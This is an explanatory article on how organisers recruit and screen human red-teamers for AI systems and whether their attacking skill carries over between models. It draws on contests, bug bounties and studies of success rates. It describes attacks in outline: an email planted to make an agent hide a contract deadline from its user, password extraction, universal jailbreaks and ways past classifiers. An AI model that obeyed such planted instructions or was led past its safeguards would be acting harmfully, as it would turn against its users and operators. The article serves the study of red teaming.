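# Selecting human adversarial testers for AI systems, and whether their skill transfers across systems

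## What do human adversarial testers do, and what would it mean for their skill to transfer?

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail in order to learn how it fails. The testers who do this may be the developer's employees, contractors, prize competitors or volunteers. Most of the work is writing. A tester sends the system text, reads the response, changes the approach, tries again, and reports any failures.

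The "red" in "red team" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Red pieces stood for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) notes that by the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the Soviet side in its simulations. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified systems, and AI developers later borrowed the term from computer security.

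People still disagree about how much "red teaming" should cover. Majumdar and colleagues want it to mean a critical review of a whole project, starting with the decision to build the system, and they think hunting for clever ways to break a finished model misses the point. They may be right about what organisations need. But contests reward finding ways to break a model, and this is the part of the job where one tester's results can be compared with another's.

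### A password and an inbox

Suppose a tester, Ana, is trying to get a password from a chatbot that has been instructed not to reveal it. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a public web game with this set-up, in which players use each password to open the next level, where the language model has a different defence. Ana asks for the password directly, and the chatbot refuses. She puts the request in a story, and it refuses again. On her ninth try, she asks about something else, and the answer reveals enough of the password for her to guess the rest.

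The following week Ana tests an email assistant. It is an agent, a program that takes its own actions to pursue a goal someone has given it, and it has tools for reading, searching and flagging mail. Only its user can talk to it, so Ana has to send a message to the user's inbox and wait for the assistant to read it. Her assignment is to write a marketing email that makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary it gives the user. The task comes from a contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Her password question is useless here, but that doesn't show whether she is still a good tester.

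Each of the two systems is a target, meaning the AI system under attack together with its filters and tools. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a target's answer as L(P; φ), where L is the system, P is the prompt and φ is the configuration, which includes the standing instructions that an application's builder puts before every conversation, the randomness of the sampling and the length limit. A tester who moves between two products can therefore change targets even if both products use the same model.

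A prompt injection, such as Ana's email, plants instructions in material a model reads and so makes the model act against its user or operator. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines both terms more broadly. It would call Ana's email an *indirect* prompt injection, because its term "prompt injection" also covers text a user types directly. Its definition of a jailbreak also includes her password question, although the application's instructions, not the model's training, forbade the answer.

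In both assignments somebody else chose the failure. The ability to cause a particular failure chosen in advance is targeted adversarial ability, and it differs from a knack for finding any fault at all. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found that crowds working against a clock tended to stay in the areas where harmful output came easily, so that harder areas could go completely untested. Someone can come out of an exercise like that with a long list of finds and no demonstrated ability to reach a goal they didn't pick. The email contest was much stricter. Contestants knew the exact action they had to cause, down to the tool call and its arguments, and in nearly every scenario the assistant's final reply also had to show no sign that anything had gone wrong. (They also saw the whole preceding conversation, which a real attacker seldom would, and Dziemian and colleagues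 accordingly treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message.)

### What a success rate counts

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a specified judge counts as successful. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt and on the choice of judge.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, excluding duplicates, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Contestants could see a model's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt to the judge, and they submitted 67,634. The same successes make up 12.8% of those submissions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model in that contest failed repeatedly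 on every behaviour, so the success rate by behaviour was 100%.

Persistence alone can account for much of a tester's success. If an input works with probability p on any one try, the chance that it works at least once in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries per request and its rival only one. At p = 0.01, 392 tries succeed at least once 98% of the time. They also put 160 supposedly harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open model from Meta, 50 times each with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, under a similar but not identical judge. A patient but unimaginative tester can therefore look as good as an inventive one if testers are ranked by goals reached, regardless of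 the number of tries.

A tester's measured success also depends on the judge. In the email contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and in most scenarios a second judge scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. Judges of the second kind make mistakes, and their mistakes may differ from one target to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A tester who moved from the first system to the second would seem to have got worse even if their skill hadn't changed.

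### Attacks, people and methods

People use "transfer" for at least three different things in this area, and evidence for one often gets quoted as evidence for another.

Attack transfer means that the same input works against a second target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that it depends on how strong the jailbreak is against the model it came from and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. No person appears in that account. Once Ana has saved a working input, a script can replay it, and whether it works says nothing further about Ana. Contest results go both ways. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, while Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had broken Alibaba's open Qwen model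 and worked on none of the closed ones. (They picked out those 95 for release, so the number isn't a rate.)

Tester transfer means that the same person succeeds against a second target, with old or new inputs. A tester's ability combines general skill, which shows against every target, and system-specific skill, which shows against only one. Suppose Ana beat the password chatbot because she had worked out that its filter looked only for the literal password. That knowledge won't help her against a system without such a filter. If she beat it because she is good at reading a refusal and guessing what triggered it, that skill may well help her with the inbox.

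One person can also teach a method to another. For example, Ana explains her idea to Ben, who has never seen the first target, and he breaks the second with an input he wrote himself. This isn't attack transfer, because the input is new, or tester transfer, because the person is new. There is some reason to expect methods to transfer this way. NIST observes that techniques for getting round restrictions are often common to different kinds of models, and it publishes a catalogue of them by kind (role-play, unusual encodings, rewording), which can itself teach testers. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of model. They also warn that contestants could see what succeeded on one model and adapt it for others, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. Such adaptation also makes it harder to judge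 a tester's skill, because if Ben breaks a second model with Ana's idea, the success is credited to Ben.

Attack transfer and tester transfer can each occur without the other. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all attack target A. The organiser then replays every successful input against target B and gives each tester the same number of new attempts at B. The table shows two invented cases.

| Case | Tester | Inputs that broke A | Of those, inputs that also broke B | New inputs that broke B |
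|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| 1 | Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Chloe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Ana | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Ben | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Chloe | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In case 1, 17 of 20 inputs carry over, so attack transfer is 85%. But only one of the three testers, Ana, succeeds against B, and she does so only by replaying inputs. If her 17 inputs all rest on one trick and the developer of B blocks it, the group has no working attacks on B. Dziemian and colleagues saw signs of a similar imbalance in their own contest, with a few skilled participants having an outsized influence on the results. Attack statistics can therefore largely reflect the work of a few people.

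In case 2, only one in ten of the inputs that broke A also works on B, so anyone who only replayed old attacks would conclude that A's problems had mostly been fixed in B. But all three testers still break B. They may have general skill, or B may be weak enough that anyone would have broken it. Distinguishing between these explanations takes a statistical model that estimates the tester's skill and the target's difficulty together.

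### What a failed attack is worth

Organisers often recruit testers with a qualifier, a trial task whose results decide who joins the pool. The qualifier has to run on an existing system. If organisers select testers on last year's model and then have them test this year's, they are assuming that the testers' skill transfers, usually without having measured whether it does.

Some models can be much harder to attack than others. Success rates in the 2026 contest ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about 200 attempts per success compared with about 12. The comparison is rough because contestants chose where to spend their effort. Still, a qualifying test on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have passed many people whose chances of success against Claude Opus 4.5 were unknown.

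A tester's skill matters mainly when they fail to break a system, because the developer then wants to treat that failure as evidence of security. A successful attack reveals a weakness whoever carries it out. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. It compares red teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If the vault stays shut, that is some evidence that it is secure, but a bank worried about con artists may learn very little by sending in people with lockpicks.

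How much a failure should reassure depends on a number nobody usually writes down. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the target has the flaw, and let d be the probability that this tester would find the flaw if it were there. After a failed attempt the probability that the flaw exists is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

A developer might think there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular flaw. If a tester who would find that flaw nine times in ten reports finding nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. The same report from a tester who would find it one time in ten lowers the probability only to about 47%.

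*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a test can be when the attacker is weak. The study attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, using methods that adapted to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences had held a fixed set of attacks to success rates as low as 1%. An automated attacker, a program (usually a language model) that writes and refines attacks without human involvement, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human contestants found 265 working attacks on one and 178 on the other. In their part of the study, people succeeded in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks had succeeded in none. The contest had more than 500 participants, so the result doesn't show what any one of them would have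 found alone. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a likely mechanism for the difference, which is that an attacker who knows the defence will tune the attack to get round it, and a test with fixed attacks leaves that out.

CSET suggests that an exercise meant to test a model's guardrails might always include a version without them, for comparison. This comparison is also a partial check on the testers. If they can't get the unguarded version to misbehave, their failure against the guarded one is almost no evidence that the guardrails work. If they can, d is above zero, though the guarded version may require skills that the unguarded one didn't test.

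The value of d depends on both the tester and the target, so an organiser who reuses last year's estimate for this year's model assumes that the tester's skill is general.

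## How are testers recruited and screened?

An organiser could roughly estimate d, the chance that a new tester would find a given flaw, by watching applicants attack a live system before admitting them. Many organisers instead rely on applicants' past work or what applicants say about themselves, and some ask for nothing.

Published reports often omit who the testers were, so it is hard to say how common each approach is. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 190 automated methods and 38 exercises with human testers. Their appendix lists only 15 of the 38 by type of tester. Nine used experts in a subject such as medicine, four used experienced red teamers (one exercise counts under both headings), two used crowdworkers and one used the general public. The true figure must be a little higher than 15, because the list omits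 a Scale AI study that describes its testers in some detail. Labels like "domain expert" also don't show how the organiser checked the testers' expertise.

The same review examines five sets of instructions, whose requirements for testers differ widely. Two require no expertise. One, from a contest, is written for entrants who already know how to break agents. Another was for cybersecurity professionals, who received $2,000 for ten hours' work. The last comes from a Korean exercise about prejudice against *jibangdae*, universities outside the Seoul area. The organisers paid $38 and wanted people who had experienced that prejudice, whom a test of jailbreaking skill would not have identified.

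### Admission without a trial

**Open crowdwork.** Researchers at Meta paid crowdworkers to chat with a bot and get it to use offensive language. The instructions, reprinted in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues, define hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, limit each message to 30 words, and tell workers to avoid openly offensive wording of their own. Neither these instructions nor those for Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study require expertise.

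That is a reasonable choice for this kind of failure, because most people can tell when a chatbot has insulted them. Meta's workers marked each reply as acceptable or not as they went along. But when a worker finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the organiser has no earlier evidence of what that worker can do.

**Application.** *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran through the security company HackerOne, paying outsiders for the flaws they reported. The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one checking what users typed and the other checking the model's answer as it appeared. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. Anthropic set ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics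 and offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of them the jailbreak got the model to answer.

About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, all but six of them through a public announcement. The form asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, did it part-time or as a hobby, or hunted bugs full-time. It also set open questions. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers got in. So the "skill" grade was a language model's opinion of what applicants had written about themselves. Most of those invited reported some experience. (The 2026 review lists this programme among those that used domain experts, which is generous, since the pool ran from university professors to what Sharma and colleagues call "motivated newcomers".)

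Only about 183 of the 405 became active, even though this required only 15 queries, including at least three that the classifiers blocked. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported time. They filed 113 reports, of which 85 counted.

No counted report answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unrestricted model's. Nine reports answered more than six at that standard. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's detail, no report answered more than five, and the best tester's combined reports answered six. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

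This is a good result for the classifiers, with several qualifications. The system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a fault that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged the response, and didn't count it against the classifiers. A real attacker could still have used that fault. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to mention the expected terms.

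Anthropic also replayed a random tenth of the testers' queries against other versions of the system. With both classifiers on, 0.5% succeeded, compared with about 14% without the classifiers and about 16% against a model with no safety training. Most of the sampled queries would therefore have failed even without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to testers changing the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, which is plausible. But the testers weren't given a session with the unguarded model, the kind of comparison that CSET's advice points towards, so the figures don't show how good they were when no filter was distorting their work.

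There is also little evidence that the application form was a good way to choose testers. The paper's appendix plots the grades of those invited but doesn't compare them with what each person later achieved.

OpenAI invites outside testers based on the areas it wants tested. Its staff usually choose those areas first because they have seen the early results, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The priorities for GPT-4 included natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 were misinformation and bias. Education, age, gender, location and languages can also affect who is in the group.

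The paper mentions no trial task. Outside testers may have either experience in adversarial testing or relevant subject knowledge, so a chemist could join without ever having attacked a model. Some of the work calls for subject knowledge. For example, scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments, which requires someone who can recognise a good protocol. Other invited testers, in the original DALL-E 2 work, found that visual substitutes for forbidden content could get past the filters on sexual images.

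OpenAI has since tried to make selection less hurried. Its *Red Teaming Network* announcement describes a standing community of "trusted and experienced experts" that the company can draw on instead of selecting testers afresh before each major release.

Official definitions of red teaming have given organisers little guidance on whom to choose. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, described red teaming as work that dedicated "red teams" usually do with adversarial methods. The definition, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, set no standard for the teams' members.

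Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, supplied the testers for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues). Most had already worked on at least three leading language models and two that also handled images or other media, before those models were released. All were native English speakers from the US or Canada with a university degree. Their work history doesn't show how often they had succeeded.

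In this study, the testers often succeeded against four versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, each with a different published defence. For each of 240 harmful behaviours, up to three testers tried in turn, each with 30 minutes and no knowledge of the others' attempts. They succeeded on between 51.7% and 87.9% of the behaviours, depending on the defence. On the three defences that Li and colleagues could also attack automatically, six automated methods combined succeeded on between 8.3% and 68.3%. The testers could use a whole conversation, which gave them an advantage because most automated attacks of that kind use a single message. Their success rates also combine the attempts of up to three people, so they don't measure any individual's ability. These testers had track records and did well, but the study had no group of beginners for comparison and didn't test how much of the success their track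 records explained.

Scale then gave its testers a harder task. Researchers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and the testers had to get it to answer 43 biosecurity questions. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, and 30 minutes was too short, so Scale dropped the time limit, let them choose their own questions and stopped after 240 hours in total. They recovered 51.2% of the answers, twice the 25.6% that the automated methods recovered combined.

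Li and colleagues suspect that attackers may need subject experience to do better. That seems likely, though the study had no biologists for comparison. The two experiments differed in their questions, time limits and judges, and the researchers warn against comparing the success rates directly. Still, the organisers had to change the rules because experienced testers were struggling, and a count of earlier projects did not predict their difficulty.

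### Admission by performance

Contests reverse the usual order of selection and testing, because anyone can enter and the organiser then hires from those who do well. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, openly recruits from its public contest site, the Arena. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian promised winners priority for jobs and internships as well as a share of $40,000. Contestants had to break as many language models as they could, as fast as they could.

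By June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) reported hiring more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from among its contestants. The Arena's front page from about the same time put Gray Swan's community at over 6,600 people, so only a very small share had found work with the company this way. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* offers clients private tests by hand-picked top performers. People who want to join them can enter weekly challenges, which Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* presents as a way to build a verified record that leads to paid work. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge to find new red teamers on its *Latest News* page. All of these sources are advertising, and the number of people hired doesn't show how well they did on clients' systems.

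A contest record is better evidence of attacking skill than a CV. Arena contests have covered chat, images, agents and planted instructions, so someone who does well across several of them has broken more than one kind of target. But the Arena's front page ranked people by total winnings, from $10,870 in first place to $4,546 in fifteenth, and prize pools ranged from $1,000 for getting OpenAI's o1 to reveal its hidden reasoning to $171,800 for attacks on agents. A ranking by money therefore favours people who entered the richest contests and had the most free time, and someone who excelled at the $1,000 contest could rank very low.

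A qualifier uses performance more directly, and the best-documented case is American. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe a virtual round that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three scenarios:

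- getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food
- getting a travel adviser to make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips
- getting a film and television guide to reveal spoilers

The aim was to cause as many violations as possible. The organisers chose the team for an in-person event from the 30 highest scorers.

That event took place in late October at a conference on machine learning and security, with an unnamed US government partner. The targets were now office productivity tools from four different owners, with abilities that included making videos and answering questions from documents. The team split in two and looked for failures in six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful as a guide for red teaming, which the first round hadn't tested. The qualifier had ranked individuals, but at this event the testers worked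 on the four systems collaboratively, according to *Red Teaming 2*, a blog post by one of those invited. The post also puts the first round at over 500 people, more than the official count.

So these people qualified partly by extracting film spoilers, and their next assignment was to attack a video generator as a team. Perhaps the skill carried over. Some arithmetic shows how much depended on it. Thirty out of 457 is the top 6.6%, and if scores follow a bell curve, that group averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Let r be the correlation between people's scores on the qualifier and the scores they would get on the new systems. If the relationship is linear, the group's expected average on the new systems is

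$$1.9 \times r$$

standard deviations above the average of everyone who enrolled. With r at 0.5, a typical member of the group would beat about 83% of the original field on the new task. With r at 0.2 the figure falls to about 65%, and with r at zero the organisers could have drawn lots.

Kennedy and colleagues don't report r or the data needed to calculate it. The event was also poorly suited to measuring r, because everyone there had scored highly in the first round. A good estimate would have required inviting some people who had scored poorly. Besides choosing the best attackers, the organisers wanted to bring members of the public into AI testing and to have people from many professions on the team. An open qualifier helps with both of those aims whether or not its scores predict anything.

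A qualifier's score can also depend on how the organiser words the task. In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found that, across 22,500 automated attacks on five open models, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined harm explicitly. The attackers were language models, so the effect on people may differ, but it would still be unwise to compare applicants who received different instructions.

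| Route | Case | What organisers went by | Live system used to select | System attacked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowdwork | Meta | No expertise required | None | A chatbot |
| Application | Anthropic | Self-described experience and written answers | None | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers |
| Invitation | OpenAI | Subject knowledge or testing experience | None described | OpenAI's new models |
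| Specialist firm | Scale AI | Earlier red-teaming work | None described | Llama 3 8B with added defences |
| Contest | Gray Swan | Contest results | Various chat, image and agent models | Clients' systems |
| Qualifier | Humane Intelligence and NIST | Score in three scenarios | Three language models | Four office tools |

### The case for going by reputation

Well-funded companies don't describe using a live trial to screen testers, although anyone designing a screen from scratch would probably start with one. Their reasons vary in strength.

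Speed is the weakest argument against auditions. Ahmad and colleagues list timing among the things to consider when choosing between internal and external testers, and a developer about to release a model can't hold auditions for months. But a company with a standing network could try people out when they join, and a trial needn't take long. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported the launch of the NIST qualifier on 23 August, and the final event opened on 24 October. In those two months the organisers enrolled 457 people, tested them on live systems and assembled a team.

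Confidentiality is a more serious reason, because outside testers often see a model before its release. Ahmad and colleagues worry that a tester could pass on a dangerous jailbreak before anyone has fixed the problem, or use early access to get ahead in research or business. A developer therefore has to know whether it can trust a person. References and a professional reputation may help it judge that, but a high score in a jailbreaking trial doesn't.

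Confidentiality prevents an open trial on the secret model, but organisers can still hold one on a public model if they accept the risk, as the NIST qualifier's organisers did, that skill may not transfer. Anthropic's programme also suggests that companies can sometimes be more open than they think. Anthropic let several hundred outsiders attack a prototype and told them how the system was built, and it limited the danger by choosing questions whose answers would not be hazardous.

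Subject knowledge is the best of the three reasons. Someone who can't tell a workable laboratory procedure from one that only looks plausible doesn't know when an attack has succeeded. They also can't tell which of two partial answers is closer to working, so they don't know which one to pursue. The Scale testers' difficulties with biosecurity fit this explanation, as does Anthropic's experience with its automated grader, which gave high marks to long technical answers that inspection showed would have been little help to anyone trying to do harm.

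The job could be split between one person who attacks and another who knows the subject and judges the results. This solves the scoring problem but helps less during the attack, unless the two work side by side, because the attacker still has to decide what to try next.

There is a good case for checking testers' knowledge and trustworthiness, but those checks don't replace a test of whether they can break a system. An organiser who needs one person with both subject knowledge and that skill has to check for both, because a biology degree doesn't show that someone can get past a refusal, and a trial on a film guide doesn't show whether they know any biology. None of the six cases describes a screen that checked for both.

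## How much do testers differ, and what predicts who will be good?

Screening testers is worthwhile only if they differ in ability and an organiser can see some sign of the difference before the work starts. Evidence on both points is easy to misread because persistent testers can look skilled.

### Fifty workers and four-fifths of the attacks

The first large measurement came from Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers paid to talk to an AI assistant and make it behave badly. The assistant ran on one of 12 models, which came in three sizes (up to 52 billion parameters) and four versions, three of them with some safety measure. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they had. Nobody could improve their record by choosing a weak model,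 so the workers are easier to compare than contestants who can move between targets.

At each turn, workers saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end of each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and on average they reported success about 35% of the time.

About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. But the count only shows who kept working. Anthropic paid most of the workers for each set of five conversations, and some of them worked faster by reusing a template and changing the words they filled in. Someone who did this could rank near the top by number of attacks while finding almost nothing new.

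Ganguli and colleagues estimated effectiveness separately. They trained a scoring model on the workers' choices between replies, used it to rate how harmless each of the assistant's replies was, and took the lowest rating in a conversation as its score. They then fitted a linear mixed-effects model to predict that score from the target's size, its safety measure, the combination of the two, how harmful the worker's stated plan was, and which of two hiring platforms the worker came from. The mixed-effects model also includes a random intercept for each worker, which measures how far their conversations tend to score above or below the prediction.

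Workers' individual scores varied, and Ganguli and colleagues concluded that some workers were particularly effective and others weren't. Each score describes a worker's typical conversation, so doing more conversations doesn't in itself improve it, but does make it more precise. If a worker succeeds on 35% of attacks, the margin of error is about ±18 percentage points after 28 attacks and ±4 after 620. For most of the 324 workers, the data could therefore only distinguish large differences in ability from luck.

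Ganguli and colleagues plot an estimate for each worker with a 95% confidence interval, but they don't report how much of the variation in scores came from the workers, or whether the prolific workers were also the effective ones. They wanted to check that a few unusual workers weren't distorting their comparison of the models, and the comparison held up after they adjusted for differences between workers.

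The personal numbers also reflect more than skill. Workers chose their own topics, and requests for advice about violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language, so workers could raise their scores by choosing easier topics. Adjusting for the stated plan probably removes only part of this effect. The numbers are therefore closer to measuring how well someone finds any fault than how well they find a specific kind. The scoring model was trained on workers' choices in these same attacks, so the most prolific workers may also have had the most influence on what counted as harmful. Each worker also got a single number for all 12 models, which assumes that someone who does well against one will do equally well against the rest.

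People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, and the agreement between them and the original worker on whether an attack had succeeded was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Later contests have been lopsided too. Persistence alone could explain why a few people had so much influence in the 2026 prompt injection contest, but the source of the most general attacks is better evidence of skill. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios, and in four of the five groups they found, every attack came from one person. The largest group had 63 variants of one idea, which between them worked on nine models. Coming up with an idea that general takes more than patience, but once the person had it, each reuse could add another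 success to their total with little effort.

### A contest that was too easy at the top

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes ai_gon3_rogu3, a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with the security training company Hack The Box in September 2025. In nine of the 11 challenges, players tried to extract protected information from an AI system. In the other two, they tried to make it misjudge something, such as the priority of a support ticket. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge. Those 217 solved a median of 10 challenges, and 72 of them solved all 11.

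Bozdemir and colleagues call the distribution of scores "bimodal", meaning it has two humps, one of testers who solved everything and another of testers who solved very little. The caption to their chart instead describes a crowd at the top with a long tail below it, and their counts fit the caption better. Seventy-two testers had 11 solves, 52 had 10, and the other 93 averaged about five, the same average as an even spread from one to nine. There may be a second hump in the tail, but the totals can be explained without one.

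The clustering of players at the top is at least partly a ceiling effect. The organisers rated ten challenges easy and only the last one medium. More than half of the active players solved all ten easy challenges, so those challenges couldn't rank these players against each other. The analysis also omits the bottom of the range, the 287 people who registered but solved nothing. Some presumably never took part, and others may have tried and failed.

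Effort is harder to rule out. The organisers logged 2,116 challenge launches, just under ten per active player, but a player could send many messages after each launch, so the launches don't give a success rate per attempt. Speed can also mislead. The median player solved their first challenge 13.6 hours after the contest opened but only about 19 minutes after first launching one, and the longer time mostly reflects when people were free to play.

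The final challenge is more informative. Players had to get past a system's rules about who could see what and extract private performance reviews, which usually took several steps. Bozdemir and colleagues compare teams that had at least ten solves with teams that had fewer, but the final challenge counts towards those solves, which exaggerates the contrast. Their figures allow a fairer comparison, based on the other ten challenges alone. (They use "players" and "teams" almost interchangeably, and the table assumes the two counts match.)

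| Result on the other ten challenges | Teams | Tried the final challenge | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved all ten | 123 | 123 | 72 |
| Missed at least one | 94 | 47 | 2 |

Among the teams that tried the final challenge, 59% of those with a perfect record solved it, compared with 4% of the others. Dropping out before the final challenge can't explain this gap, since every team counted here at least launched it, but the stronger teams may have spent longer on it. Luck also played some part, because the models' answers were partly random and a good approach could sometimes fail.

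This is fairly strong evidence that results on easy tasks predict results on a harder one, at least within a single contest. It also suggests that the 123 teams differed in ways the ten easy challenges did not reveal, since 51 of them tried the final challenge and failed.

A contest can also be too hard to show which testers are better. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which reports on another prompt injection contest, lists 12 levels with different combinations of models and defences. Twenty-three teams solved one level, and none solved the level that combined GPT-4o-mini with all the defences. That result is some evidence about the defences, but it can't be used to rank the teams. To compare testers, an organiser needs tasks that some of them solve and others don't.

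### Experts by their own account

An organiser without any contest results can still ask applicants how experienced they are. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well this predicts success in *Don't Listen To Me*. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who chose 5 or lower were the "novices", and the 46 who chose 6 or higher were the "experts". Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help them write attacks. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, with no limit on attempts, and could stop at any time.

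Yu and colleagues graded each response on a four-point scale, from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a detailed answer), and calculated each person's best score and total score. Experts did better on both measures, and some novices got only refusals. The researchers read this difference from charts and report no significance test for it, so it isn't clear how much of it could be due to chance.

Neither measure is a success rate per attempt. The sum rewards volume, so 20 vague answers worth 1 point each beat five detailed answers worth 3 each. Yu and colleagues use the sum to identify people who succeeded several times in different ways, but it also favours anyone who kept going after succeeding. The best score depends less on volume, though more attempts still give a tester more chances of a good result.

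Thirty-nine of the 46 novices simply asked for the fake story, compared with 11 of the experts, and this never worked. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too. Experts therefore wasted fewer attempts, which would raise their success rate per attempt even if their best ideas were no better than the novices'.

Forty-one of the experts imitated published jailbreaks, in many cases down to the keywords. The novices' approaches were more varied. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because they knew fewer examples. Some novices presented the request as a way of protecting people, and everyone who did this got at least one detailed answer. Being an "expert" in this study therefore largely meant knowing which jailbreaks were circulating online, and that knowledge is useful only until the developer blocks them.

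Yu and colleagues found that help from ChatGPT made no significant difference to people's best scores (p = 0.1159, against a threshold of 0.1). Their test statistic of −1.44 would give a p-value of about 0.15 in an ordinary two-sided test, which doesn't match the reported value but is also above the threshold. The statistic corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between people with help and people without. A study of this size would miss a real gap that large more often than it would detect it, so the result is weak evidence that AI help is useless. The help was also restricted, since ChatGPT refused when nine of the 46 people with access asked it outright to write a jailbreak.

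Yu and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings are subjective, but they argue that the ratings must have captured something real because the two groups differed in both approach and success. That seems right, but the ratings may have partly measured earlier success against the same model. Everyone in the study had already used ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, the model they then attacked. Participants who had jailbroken it before had a good reason to rate themselves highly. The study doesn't show whether the ratings would predict success against a different model.

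The study also covered a narrow range of people and tasks. Few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, none were over 45, and the single request was for something that needs no specialist knowledge to recognise. Everyone who finished received the same $15 gift card, so participants had little reason to exaggerate, unlike applicants for a paid testing programme.

Anthropic's bug bounty had a harder target and far more people, so it could have tested self-described experience better, but Sharma and colleagues don't compare results by experience level. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides more recent evidence that expertise helps. Domain experts put together attacks from a pool of known techniques, and these succeeded more often, on every model, than random combinations from the same pool. But random combinations are easy to beat, and a thoughtful beginner might beat them too.

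### What practitioners have in common

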